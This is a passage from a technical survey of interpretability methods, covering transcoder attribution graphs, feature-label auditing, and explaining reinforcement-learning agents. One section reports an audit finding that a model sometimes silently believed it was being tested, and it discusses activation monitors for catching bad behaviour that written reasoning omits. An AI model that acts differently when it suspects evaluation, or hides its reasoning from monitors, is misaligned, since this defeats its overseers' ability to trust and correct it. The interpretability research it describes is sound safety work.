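A list of features doesn't show how they work together. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAE features are poorly suited to tracing these interactions. Each feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so following one feature's effect on another through a feed-forward network produces an unmanageably large circuit.

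A transcoder avoids this by imitating the feed-forward network. It reads the network's input and learns to predict its output using sparse features. Ameisen and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. If **x**⁽ˡ⁾ is the residual stream at layer *l*, the features and the predicted output are

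**a**⁽ˡ⁾ = JumpReLU(**E**⁽ˡ⁾**x**⁽ˡ⁾),

**ŷ**⁽ˡ⁾ = Σₖ **D**⁽ᵏ→ˡ⁾**a**⁽ᵏ⁾,

where the sum covers layer *l* and those before it. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimizes the squared error of **ŷ**⁽ˡ⁾ over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features.

Replacing the feed-forward networks with the transcoder creates a "replacement model". In a test on an 18-layer model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token on 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident, but the replacement was still too inaccurate to stand in for the original.

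For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the difference between each feed-forward network's true output and the transcoder's prediction as an error term. They also fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. These corrections force the replacement to give exactly the same output as the original, but it may still reach that output in a different way.

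The attribution graph describes this corrected replacement. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. The edge from node *s* to node *t* has the weight

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) *w*(*s* → *t*),

where *a*(*s*) is the activation of *s* and *w*(*s* → *t*) is the strength of the connection between them. Because the attention weights are fixed, the input to a feature is just the sum of its incoming edges.

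In a made-up example, a target feature has three incoming edges. The first comes from a feature with activation 2 through a connection of 0.6, so it adds 1.2. The second comes from a feature with activation 1 through a connection of 0.5, so it adds 0.5. The third comes from an error term and adds 0.3, which brings the total to 2.0. Removing the first feature should reduce the total to 0.8, which would switch the target feature off if its threshold is 1. An analyst can test this prediction but can't use the graph to explain the 0.3, because error terms have no incoming edges.

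Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning step keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers explore the remaining hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges in an interactive display. They group similar features by hand because clustering didn't reliably produce the groups they needed.

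One prompt contains the name of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, "N". The model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote their first letters, and these lead to a feature that promotes the output "DAG". This graph describes one answer to one prompt, whereas Summit's graphs combine many images of a class.

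Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. They multiplied the activations of a chosen group of features by −1 and checked whether later groups and the output changed as the graph predicted. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group weakened the features for saying "DA".

A more detailed test used Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. The graph had one path for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the approximate-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Adding 9 to 9 would explain the final 8, but suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. The results support the two paths well, although the exact wrong answers are hard to predict.

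These experiments are much stronger evidence than a graph alone, but they have limits. For each intervention in the acronym tests, the researchers chose the range of layers that reduced the output most, which makes a clear effect more likely. They also kept the attention weights fixed, as they had when building the graph, so neither the graph nor the tests can show why the model attends to one word rather than another. For example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect its main effect is on attention.

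Anthropic has since released tools for making such graphs, and Neuronpedia hosts them in an interactive viewer. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that researchers from five organizations have also replicated and extended the work. Users still have to rely on labels to understand the nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues found labels written by people generally more reliable than automatic ones.

### Three experts sort 16,384 features

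Kim and colleagues' system, DECODE, helps researchers find out which labels to trust and what went wrong with the rest. The test used all 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b. Each feature had 20 passages, labels from three language models and nine scores.

The analyst works in three stages. In the first, the analyst compares pairs of features with similar directions to see whether they split one concept arbitrarily. In the second, the analyst reads the passages and decides whether the labels fit. In the third, the analyst decides whether a label is bad because the explainer missed a pattern or because the SAE produced a feature without one. At every stage, a classifier learns from the analyst's decisions and extends them to the remaining features. The software first suggests typical cases for the analyst to label, then uncertain ones, and finally those on which different classifiers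 disagree.

DECODE also measures how much the three explainers agree. It groups similar phrases from their labels and gives more weight to groups that include more explainers. If each label is a single phrase and two of the three match, the score is 1/3. The score is 1 only when every phrase in each label has a match in the other two.

Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on the task. The table shows how many features are in each category, including those the classifier assigned.

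| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels fit the passages | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no common pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The labels miss a surface pattern, such as part of a word | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels miss a common topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
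| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By this count, 45% to 51% of features were well explained and about 43% to 46% were noisy. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE, so retraining it would help more than improving the explainer's prompt.

The percentages are less reliable than the experts' agreement suggests. Each expert assigned a final category by hand to only 85 to 106 features, less than 1% of the total. The default settings may also have made their totals more similar. At the second stage, the software automatically marks features with low label scores as needing revision, and Kim and colleagues chose the default cut-off partly to make the two groups about equal in size. Users could move the cut-off or correct a feature's category later, but the default would tend to produce a nearly even split.

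To check the experts' work, Kim and colleagues made a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had put into a final category by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors labelled these features independently, and the author then chose the final labels after consulting the model's reasons. The reference labels are therefore one person's careful judgement, made with a model's help, rather than an independent ground truth.

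The comparison uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Label scores and fixed cut-offs, no person | 0.36 |
| One expert, manual and automatic labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |
| One expert, manual labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
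| One expert, automatic labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

Individual experts barely beat the scores overall, but they made different mistakes. The scores identified only 10% of the noisy features and rated 58% of them as well explained. The experts caught 67% to 87% of the noisy features but were too strict with good ones. The experts' mistakes are probably less harmful for someone choosing features for a safety audit, since a meaningless feature with a convincing label could mislead the audit.

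The automatic labels did badly partly because the software had given the experts ambiguous features to judge. Each classifier learned how one expert judged a few hard cases, and some of the rarest categories had as few as two examples. The reference set consists of the same kind of hard cases, so the automatic labels may be better on ordinary features. Nobody measured this on a random sample, although one expert suggested that the system show users one to check.

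The group's score of 0.62 comes from a reference set that contains only features one of the three experts had labelled by hand, so the group had a manual label for every feature in it. Replacing automatic labels with manual ones produced a net gain of 158 correct labels across the three sessions, while majority voting added 9. The score shows that manual labels are much better than automatic ones, but it doesn't apply to the other 16,151 features, which no expert had put into a final category by hand.

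In the sessions, experts also noticed things that the scores miss. One expert compared a feature for words such as "station" and "Stanford" with another for "state", and realized that the first covered words beginning with "sta" except "state". Each label was accurate for its own feature, so the problem was visible only when the two were compared. Another expert read the explainers' shared phrases before the passages. For one feature, the expert rejected the phrase "missing" after finding few matches, then accepted it after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted". The two experts who read the passages first made no such reversals. One expert also wanted to test an idea by typing in new text, which ConceptViz allows and DECODE doesn't.

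### Translating activations directly into text

Some newer methods do not use a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Reinforcement learning adjusts both copies to reduce the reconstruction error. The method works like an SAE, except that the intermediate representation is text instead of a sparse list of numbers.

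An analyst can read the descriptions without looking up thousands of features. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards only reconstruction, so a description could help rebuild the vector and still mislead a human reader.

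The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also turns activations into readable concepts. It applies a fixed linear map to each layer, which is an average of gradients over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, instead grouped similar activations, fitted a map to each group and mostly discarded the groups that gave poor results. In their tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Neuronpedia hosts an interactive demonstration.

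These methods fit a wider change in research priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes their team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) similarly explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to fully understand a model's mechanisms, but now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written output may miss bad behaviour. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

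## Reinforcement learning agents that act on what they currently see

Much of the early work on explaining deep reinforcement learning agents used Atari games and convolutional networks that choose each action from one frame or a few recent ones. Projections, saliency maps and attribution run on such networks with little change. The explanations people drew from these methods transferred less well, and several failed when researchers altered the game and watched how the agent responded.

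### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

A set of labelled photographs lets an analyst list a classifier's mistakes and start from there. Nobody labels an agent's individual actions. The environment supplies only rewards, which may arrive long after the actions that earned them. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, define the return at time *t*, which training tries to maximize, as

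*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

up to the end of the episode. Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and the discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value of action *a* in state *s* is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R*ₜ | *s*ₜ = *s*, *a*ₜ = *a*].

Suppose *γ* is 0.9. One action earns a reward of 1 at once and nothing later, while another earns nothing for two steps and then a reward of 2. Their Q-values are 1 and 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, so the second action is better even though its immediate reward is zero.

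A deep Q-network (DQN) takes the last four frames of a game as input and estimates a Q-value for every possible action. Training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *s*′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. An older copy of the same network computes the second term, so the training target is itself partly an estimate.

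The agent's inputs also depend on its earlier actions. A record of its play contains long runs of nearly identical frames and nothing from situations that its policy avoids. Zahavy and colleagues' agent for Seaquest, a submarine game, never visited the bottom third of the screen, so no recording of its play could show how it would act there. Small details can also matter a lot. Surfacing refills the submarine's oxygen if it has a diver on board, but the player loses a life if it doesn't, and only a few pixels show whether a diver is on board.

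Finally, the analyst has to decide what to explain. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. A saliency map may help explain why a paddle moved left just now, but no single frame contains the explanation if the paddle moved because the agent has spent the last minute digging a tunnel.

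### Maps of a Q-network's states

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., DeepMind, 2015) describes the deep Q-network and includes a t-SNE map of its last hidden layer. Each dot is a moment in Space Invaders, coloured by the return that the network predicted. Some screens that looked quite different but had similar predicted returns ended up close together. The similar returns are partly to be expected, because the Q-values are weighted sums of that layer's activations, so two states with nearly the same activations must have nearly the same Q-values.

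Zahavy and colleagues built an interactive tool around such maps. They recorded the layer's 512 activations for 120,000 states of each game, reduced them to 50 dimensions with PCA and applied t-SNE. Users could colour the dots by predicted value, time, reward or action, or by facts the researchers had extracted from the screen, such as the ball's position, the number of missing bricks or the submarine's oxygen level. Clicking a dot displayed the frame and a saliency map, and buttons stepped through the episode in either direction. A three-dimensional version drew arrows between successive states.

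In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side, so that the ball gets above the bricks and keeps hitting them from there. Three clusters on the map held states in which the agent was digging on the left, which differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished. It then moved to clusters in which the ball was above or below the bricks. Colouring the dots by time revealed a weakness when few bricks remained. The agent kept returning to the same states as the ball bounced around without hitting a brick.

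The Seaquest map separated states by oxygen level and by whether the agent had picked up a diver. Bringing six divers to the surface earns a large bonus, but the agent's predicted value didn't rise when a diver was nearby or on board. The agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. Zahavy and colleagues partly blame reward clipping, a step in DQN training that limits every reward to between −1 and 1. After clipping, a rescue worth 1,000 points counts no more than shooting an enemy worth 20. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report testing it by retraining the agent without clipping.

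Clusters need even more careful interpretation here than on a map of photographs. Successive frames are so alike that their activations will be close whatever the network has learned, so a cluster may just be one stretch of play. A map from an untrained network, like the ones Rauber and colleagues made for classifiers, would help show how much of the grouping comes from training. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) examines whether these networks group frames by meaning.

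### Turning the clusters into a model of the policy

A map of 120,000 dots doesn't show a strategy clearly, so Zahavy and colleagues condensed it into a small graph. They represented each state by its two t-SNE coordinates and predicted value, then grouped the states with a variant of k-means, a method that assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest average. The variant also uses the states just before and after each state, which keeps continuous stretches of play together.

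Each cluster becomes a state of the simplified model, and each move from one cluster to another becomes a "skill". The software counts these moves to estimate the probability of each skill, and also estimates its average length and reward. For example, if the agent left cluster 1 ten times, going to cluster 2 eight times and to cluster 3 twice, the estimated probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Zahavy and colleagues built many models with 15 to 25 clusters and chose one that scored well on four criteria, such as how well its values matched the observed ones and how rarely the agent moved between clusters. For Breakout, the resulting graph recovered most of the stages that they had found by hand.

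They tested whether the model could warn of poor play. After building it from 100 episodes, they estimated the probabilities of moves between clusters separately for the best and worst of these episodes. On 60 new episodes, the software raised an alarm once the agent's moves looked more like those of the worst episodes. The episodes without an alarm scored higher than the average of all 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. So in the first two games, the clusters help predict how an episode will turn out. They suggest handing control to a person after an alarm, but nobody took over in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether this would have improved the bad episodes.

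The software builds the graph by clustering t-SNE coordinates instead of the original activations, so a misleading gap in the t-SNE map can appear in the graph as a false boundary between two stages of the agent's strategy.

### From the whole of training to a single segment

Zahavy and colleagues examined agents that had finished training. Wang, Gou and colleagues (2019), in *DQNViz*, wanted to see what an agent learns along the way and when. Their interface has four levels, and a related patent application by Gou, Yang and Zhang (2019), *Method, System, and Computer Program Product for Implementing Reinforcement Learning*, describes how they connect:

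- The top level summarises all of training, which alternates between periods of learning and periods of testing.
- Selecting one period, or epoch, opens charts of its test play, which lasts 25,000 game steps in Breakout.
- Selecting an episode shows the agent's whole course from the start of the game to the end.
- The most detailed level covers a short segment, with its actions, the network's units, and an average screen or saliency map.

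At the third level, the analyst can search for behaviour patterns. The software stores each Breakout action as a digit, with 0 for staying still, 1 for firing the ball, 2 for right and 3 for left. The search `(20*30*){5,}` finds places where the paddle steps right and then left at least five times in succession, with or without pauses. The analyst can search rewards in the same way. A brick is worth 1, 4 or 7 points depending on its row, so five or more rewards of 7 with only zeros between them mean that the ball keeps hitting the top rows, as it does after the agent has dug a tunnel.

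Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes hesitated, moving back and forth without purpose, or repeated the same cycle of movements over and over. DQN training includes random actions so that the agent tries new things, usually at a fixed rate. The display showed some random actions ending a pointless cycle, and others interrupting a deliberate move and costing the agent a life. The team therefore replaced the fixed rate with a rule that triggers a random action when the software detects such a cycle. These are their averages over ten runs of 25,000 steps:

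| When the agent acts randomly | Random actions | Episodes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of steps | 1,269.4 | 16.6 | 4,198.6 |
| 2% of steps | 492.1 | 9.9 | 3,780.8 |
| When a pattern appears | 503.0 | 11.4 | 4,899.2 |

In the second row, a fixed rate produced about as many random actions as the new rule but earned much less, so the timing of the actions seems to matter, not just their number. This is one of the few cases in which a display led to a change that the researchers then measured. However, the patterns are specific to Breakout. *ReLVis* (Saldanha et al., 2019) criticized DQNViz for being specialized to one environment with a small set of separate actions. A robot arm that can turn by any angle, for example, doesn't produce a string of digits to search.

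The most detailed level is also the least reliable. Its saliency maps come from Guided Backpropagation, a method whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a classifier's weights. The search for movement patterns avoids this problem because it uses only the record of what the agent did.

DQNViz is for people who train agents. PolicyExplainer, an interface for non-experts, displays an agent's states, policy and expected future rewards. Users can ask why the agent takes an action, why it doesn't take another, and when it takes a given action.

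### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient-based saliency maps of Atari frames hard to read. They proposed removing information from one small region at a time and measuring how much the policy changes. If **x** is the current frame, **b** a blurred copy of it, and **m** a soft circular mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, the altered frame is

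**x**′ = (1 − **m**) ⊙ **x** + **m** ⊙ **b**.

The score of that point is half the squared change in the policy's outputs,

*S* = ½ ‖**π**(**x**) − **π**(**x**′)‖²,

where **π** holds one number per action before softmax turns them into probabilities. With two actions, suppose that blurring the ball changes the outputs from (2, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). Each output changes by 0.5, so the score is ½ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. The probability of the first action falls from 88% to 73%.

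Greydanus and colleagues chose these raw outputs because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities. But if a blur changed the outputs from (2, 0) to (3, 1), the score would be 1, four times as high, while the probabilities would stay the same, because softmax depends only on the difference between the outputs. A bright region may therefore have no effect on what the agent does. The score also doesn't show which action the region favours.

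The team computed a score at every fifth pixel in each direction and drew the results over videos of the agents playing. A second map showed which regions affected the critic, the part of the network that predicts the return. The maps also helped the team find possible problems in agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, partly trained agents responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts chasing them, so the researchers checked the rewards and noticed that the agent received no penalty for being caught.

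They also tested the method on agents with a known flaw. They added a few pixels to the top of each frame that encoded the action an expert agent would choose, then trained new agents to imitate the expert. These agents could overfit by reading the answer from the extra pixels. For control agents, the extra pixels were random, so they had to use the rest of the frame. Both kinds reached at least human-level scores in all three games, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The difference was clear in the saliency maps, where only the overfitted agents' maps highlighted the extra pixels.

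This is a good test because the researchers knew the right answer beforehand. But it's an easy one because it uses a single strong cue, in a fixed place, that has nothing to do with the game. Most explanations of agents involve a concept such as aiming or avoiding, and a map can't confirm those just by highlighting the right spot.

A dark region can also be misleading. In Pong, blurring the ball hardly changed the policy while the agent positioned its paddle for a winning shot. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that beats this particular opponent. But their agents had an LSTM, and the blur affected only the current frame. The agent could have tracked the ball from earlier frames, in which case blurring it in one frame would change little even if the ball's path mattered a great deal.

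### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers were using such maps and found that 11 papers used saliency maps to make 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims went beyond where the agent was "focusing" to suggest what it had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim in Zahavy and colleagues' paper that the Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

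Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. If such a claim is right, the saliency should follow the objects when they move. To test this, the team used ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets researchers set the positions of objects and then draws a normal screen. Blurring pixels can't test it, because it produces screens that the game would never display. They tested three claims on agents without memory, using three kinds of saliency map.

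The first was the well-known claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. The tunnel was highly salient in the original frame, but when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, it became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together didn't preserve the pattern either. The agent therefore hadn't learned a concept of a tunnel that applies anywhere on the screen. It may still have learned to use a tunnel in one place, much as Zahavy and colleagues' agent always dug on the left.

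The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent might use it to track its place in a memorised route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. Rewards fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the interventions, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.274.

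This result partly supports the use of saliency maps. They had correctly indicated that the agent used the score, which nobody would expect a sensible player to do. Zahavy and colleagues had suspected the same of DQN agents after seeing those agents' maps. But the maps couldn't show how the agent used the score, or which changes to it would do the most harm.

The third claim, based on watching episodes, was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. Data from 1,000 frames undermined it. Distance and saliency had a statistically significant correlation for only two of the five enemies, and both correlations were weak, one positive and one negative. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, they found no significant effect on saliency for any of the five.

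Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. Their experiments show that an experienced viewer can see a pattern that isn't there, and that editing the game can expose the mistake. The experiments cover one training method and two games, so they don't show how often claims based on saliency maps are wrong. Edits to the game are harder to interpret for agents with memory, because each change can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

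### Finding and removing what an agent detects

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) edited the network rather than the game, which Atrey and colleagues had edited. They trained a convolutional agent on CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new layout for every level. The agent has to reach a coin at the end of each level while avoiding enemies and buzzsaws. To avoid displaying several frames at once, the researchers used a network without memory and painted the agent's speed into a corner of each frame.

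Like Olah and colleagues' work on image classifiers, their interface combines attribution to a hidden layer with non-negative matrix factorization. The researchers computed the attributions with Integrated Gradients, which divides the predicted chance of success among the activations in the network's third convolutional layer. They then grouped the channels by factorizing the attributions rather than the activations, to favour groups that matter to the prediction. The groups responded to recognisable objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. The interface marks each object in its own colour and shows objects that raise the predicted chance of success separately from those that lower it. The analyst can play through a whole episode.

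Hilton and colleagues had no labels to identify mistakes, so they searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. At one, the predicted chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. In one failed level, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw from view, and the agent, which had no memory of it, moved too far and could no longer avoid a collision.

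To test whether the groups do what their labels suggest, the researchers removed them. If **v** is the direction of a group in activation space, multiplying the activations by

**P** = **1** − **vv**ᵀ / ‖**v**‖²,

where **1** is the identity matrix, deletes the part that points along **v** and keeps the rest. Here **v** was usually close to a single channel, so the edit nearly amounted to zeroing that channel. The researchers built **P** into the next layer's weights and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels.

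| Agent | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw group | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy group | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly caused the failures the labels predict, which is strong evidence that the agent uses these groups to avoid those objects. Collisions with right-moving enemies may have risen because enemies can turn around. The last row shows that the edited agent could still detect buzzsaws in some way the analysis missed, since an agent that couldn't detect them at all would fail about 32% of levels. Repeating the procedure never made the agent more than about half blind to buzzsaws without damaging its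 other abilities.

The edits support the labels better than they support individual attribution scores, some of which had the wrong sign. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that this happens when objects appear together. For instance, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the prediction by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the right total, but the second gives the wall a negative score when it should be positive.

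The same overlap makes it hard to say what an agent is pursuing. Other researchers later trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right, and the agents learned to move right instead of going for the coin. A positive score for the coin would not have ruled this out.

### Varied levels and readable features

Synthesizing images worked reasonably well on classifiers but failed on this agent. Beyond the first layer, Hilton and colleagues got only featureless clouds of colour, and none of their changes to the method or the training made a noticeable difference. They suspect the network recognises objects from small arrangements of pixels. Such shortcuts work on the narrow range of images in the game but give unpredictable results on the unusual images an optimizer produces.

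Patches from real frames worked much better, as they had for Borowski and colleagues' participants. But a game screen has a fixed layout, and the same channel can represent different things in different places. The researchers looked up the strongest examples separately for each position and found that the group for coins also responded to the speed display in the corner when the agent was moving right at full speed. A single ranking of top images could easily miss this.

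Hilton and colleagues also noticed that all the readable features were in the layer that detects objects, and that CoinRun varies the layout of objects from one game level to the next. They propose that readable features tend to develop at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data are varied enough at that level. An agent trained on only a few game levels can memorise them without learning what a buzzsaw looks like in general.

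To test this, they trained agents on different numbers of levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers then rated how many of each agent's features were readable. The percentages below are averaged over the agents, and those in the last column are also averaged over the raters.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
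| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so their training scores would not have revealed the difference. The overall trend is clear, but individual ratings are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess which agents had seen few levels, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

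If it is right, it would help to explain the results on Atari. Those games repeat the same few screens, so an agent can do well by learning what to do in particular places. Such an agent would not recognize a tunnel as the same thing after it moved. On this view, analysts often looked for general concepts that Atari agents did not need to learn in training.

### Mapping a policy's response to position

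Visual displays are now a small part of research on explaining agents. Saulières's survey, which covers papers up to 2024, divides methods for explaining whole policies into four groups. Methods in the largest group, which has 88 works, either train a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, or fit one to imitate an existing policy. Visual analysis, which includes maps of Q-networks, is apparently the smallest group.

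*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds Atrey and colleagues' approach of moving objects into the display. It studies simulated swarms in which every agent runs a small network without memory. The networks read lists of positions and directions instead of pixels, so the researchers can move an agent without redrawing a screen. They place a virtual agent, invisible to the others, at each point of the space in turn, feed its network what it would observe there, and colour the point by the network's output.

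In a predator-prey chase, the resulting map showed how sharply a prey agent would turn at each point. The colours changed along the lines where two predators were equally close, and the actual prey agents gathered there. Training had rewarded them only for avoiding predators, not for gathering, with small penalties for using energy. A conventional saliency map could show that the nearest predator matters to a prey agent's next turn, but it wouldn't reveal these lines.

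Mi and colleagues also checked which inputs the behaviour needs by hiding them and training new agents. If the prey no longer gather, agents apparently can't learn to do so without that input. This doesn't prove that the original agents used the input the way the map suggests, because retraining produces a different policy. Hiding the input from the original network would test that more directly, but the resulting observations could be unlike any in its training.

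## Reinforcement learning agents with memory

The CoinRun agent in the previous section failed a level because an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw and the agent had no memory of it. Agents that see only part of their surroundings face this problem constantly, so researchers usually give them a recurrent network. Visual analytics systems can display how the network's hidden state changes over an episode, and experts who used them proposed meanings for some of the state's dimensions. The strongest evidence about what this memory does comes from later experiments that erased or overwrote parts of it.

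### Why a partial view calls for memory

Saulières defines a partially observable problem as one in which the agent's observation gives incomplete information about its state. Two different situations can therefore look the same. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 for picking up a red armour if it already has the green one, and −0.25 if it doesn't. The two situations are equally common, and the agent sees the same image in both. A policy without memory has to treat them alike, so the best it can do is always take the red armour, for an average reward of (0.5 − 0.25)/2 = 0.125. An agent that remembers whether it has the green armour can leave the red one when it doesn't, which raises the average to 0.5/2 = 0.25.

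The four frames a deep Q-network receives are a kind of short memory. They can show which way a ball is moving, but not an item that left the screen 100 steps ago. A recurrent network has no fixed limit on how far back its memory can reach. The agent chooses actions from the network's hidden state, which mixes its current observation with information kept from earlier steps, and a chart of the hidden state doesn't separate the two.

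### DRLViz

Jaunet and colleagues built DRLViz for an agent in ViZDoom, a research simulator based on the video game *Doom*. The agent has to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue "soul-sphere", in that order. The simulator places the walls and items at random in every episode, and the agent sees only a 90-degree view ahead. Each correct item adds 0.5 to the reward. A wrong item subtracts 0.25 and ends the episode. The episode also ends if the agent reaches the limit of 525 steps. Every step subtracts 0.0001, or about 0.05 over a full episode, so the rewards give almost no information about whether any single step was good.

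Three convolutional layers process each image, and a GRU combines the result with its previous hidden state to produce a new 128-dimensional hidden state. A final layer turns the new state into probabilities for five actions: forward, left, right, forward while turning left, and forward while turning right. The trained agent always takes the most probable action.

The main view in DRLViz is a heatmap with one row per dimension and one column per step, or up to 67,200 cells. Blue cells are negative, orange cells are positive, and values near zero are grey. As in LSTMVis, the analyst selects a stretch of time and looks for the dimensions that behave distinctively during it. LSTMVis draws each dimension as a line, but Jaunet and colleagues chose coloured stripes to make trends stand out in dense data, and because the columns line up with other timelines below. Beyond about 1,200 steps or 1,000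 dimensions, each cell is smaller than a pixel.

Strobelt and colleagues had rejected heatmaps for LSTMVis partly because neighbouring rows look related when they aren't. DRLViz lets the analyst reorder the rows, over the whole episode or a selected interval. If *h*ᵢ(*t*) is the value of dimension *i* at step *t*, the criteria are:

- Activation: Σₜ |*h*ᵢ(*t*)|, the total size of the dimension's values.
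- Change: Σₜ |*h*ᵢ(*t*) − *h*ᵢ(*t* + 1)|, the total movement from step to step.
- Stable: 1 divided by the change.
- Similar: the absolute difference between the dimension's average over the episode and its average over the selected interval. Despite the name, this is highest for dimensions that behave differently during the interval.

Another option is to arrange the rows by a one-dimensional t-SNE projection. The choice of criterion matters a lot, as an example with three made-up dimensions shows. The selected interval in this example is the last three of six steps.

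| Dimension | Values | Activation | Change | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.8 at every step | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |

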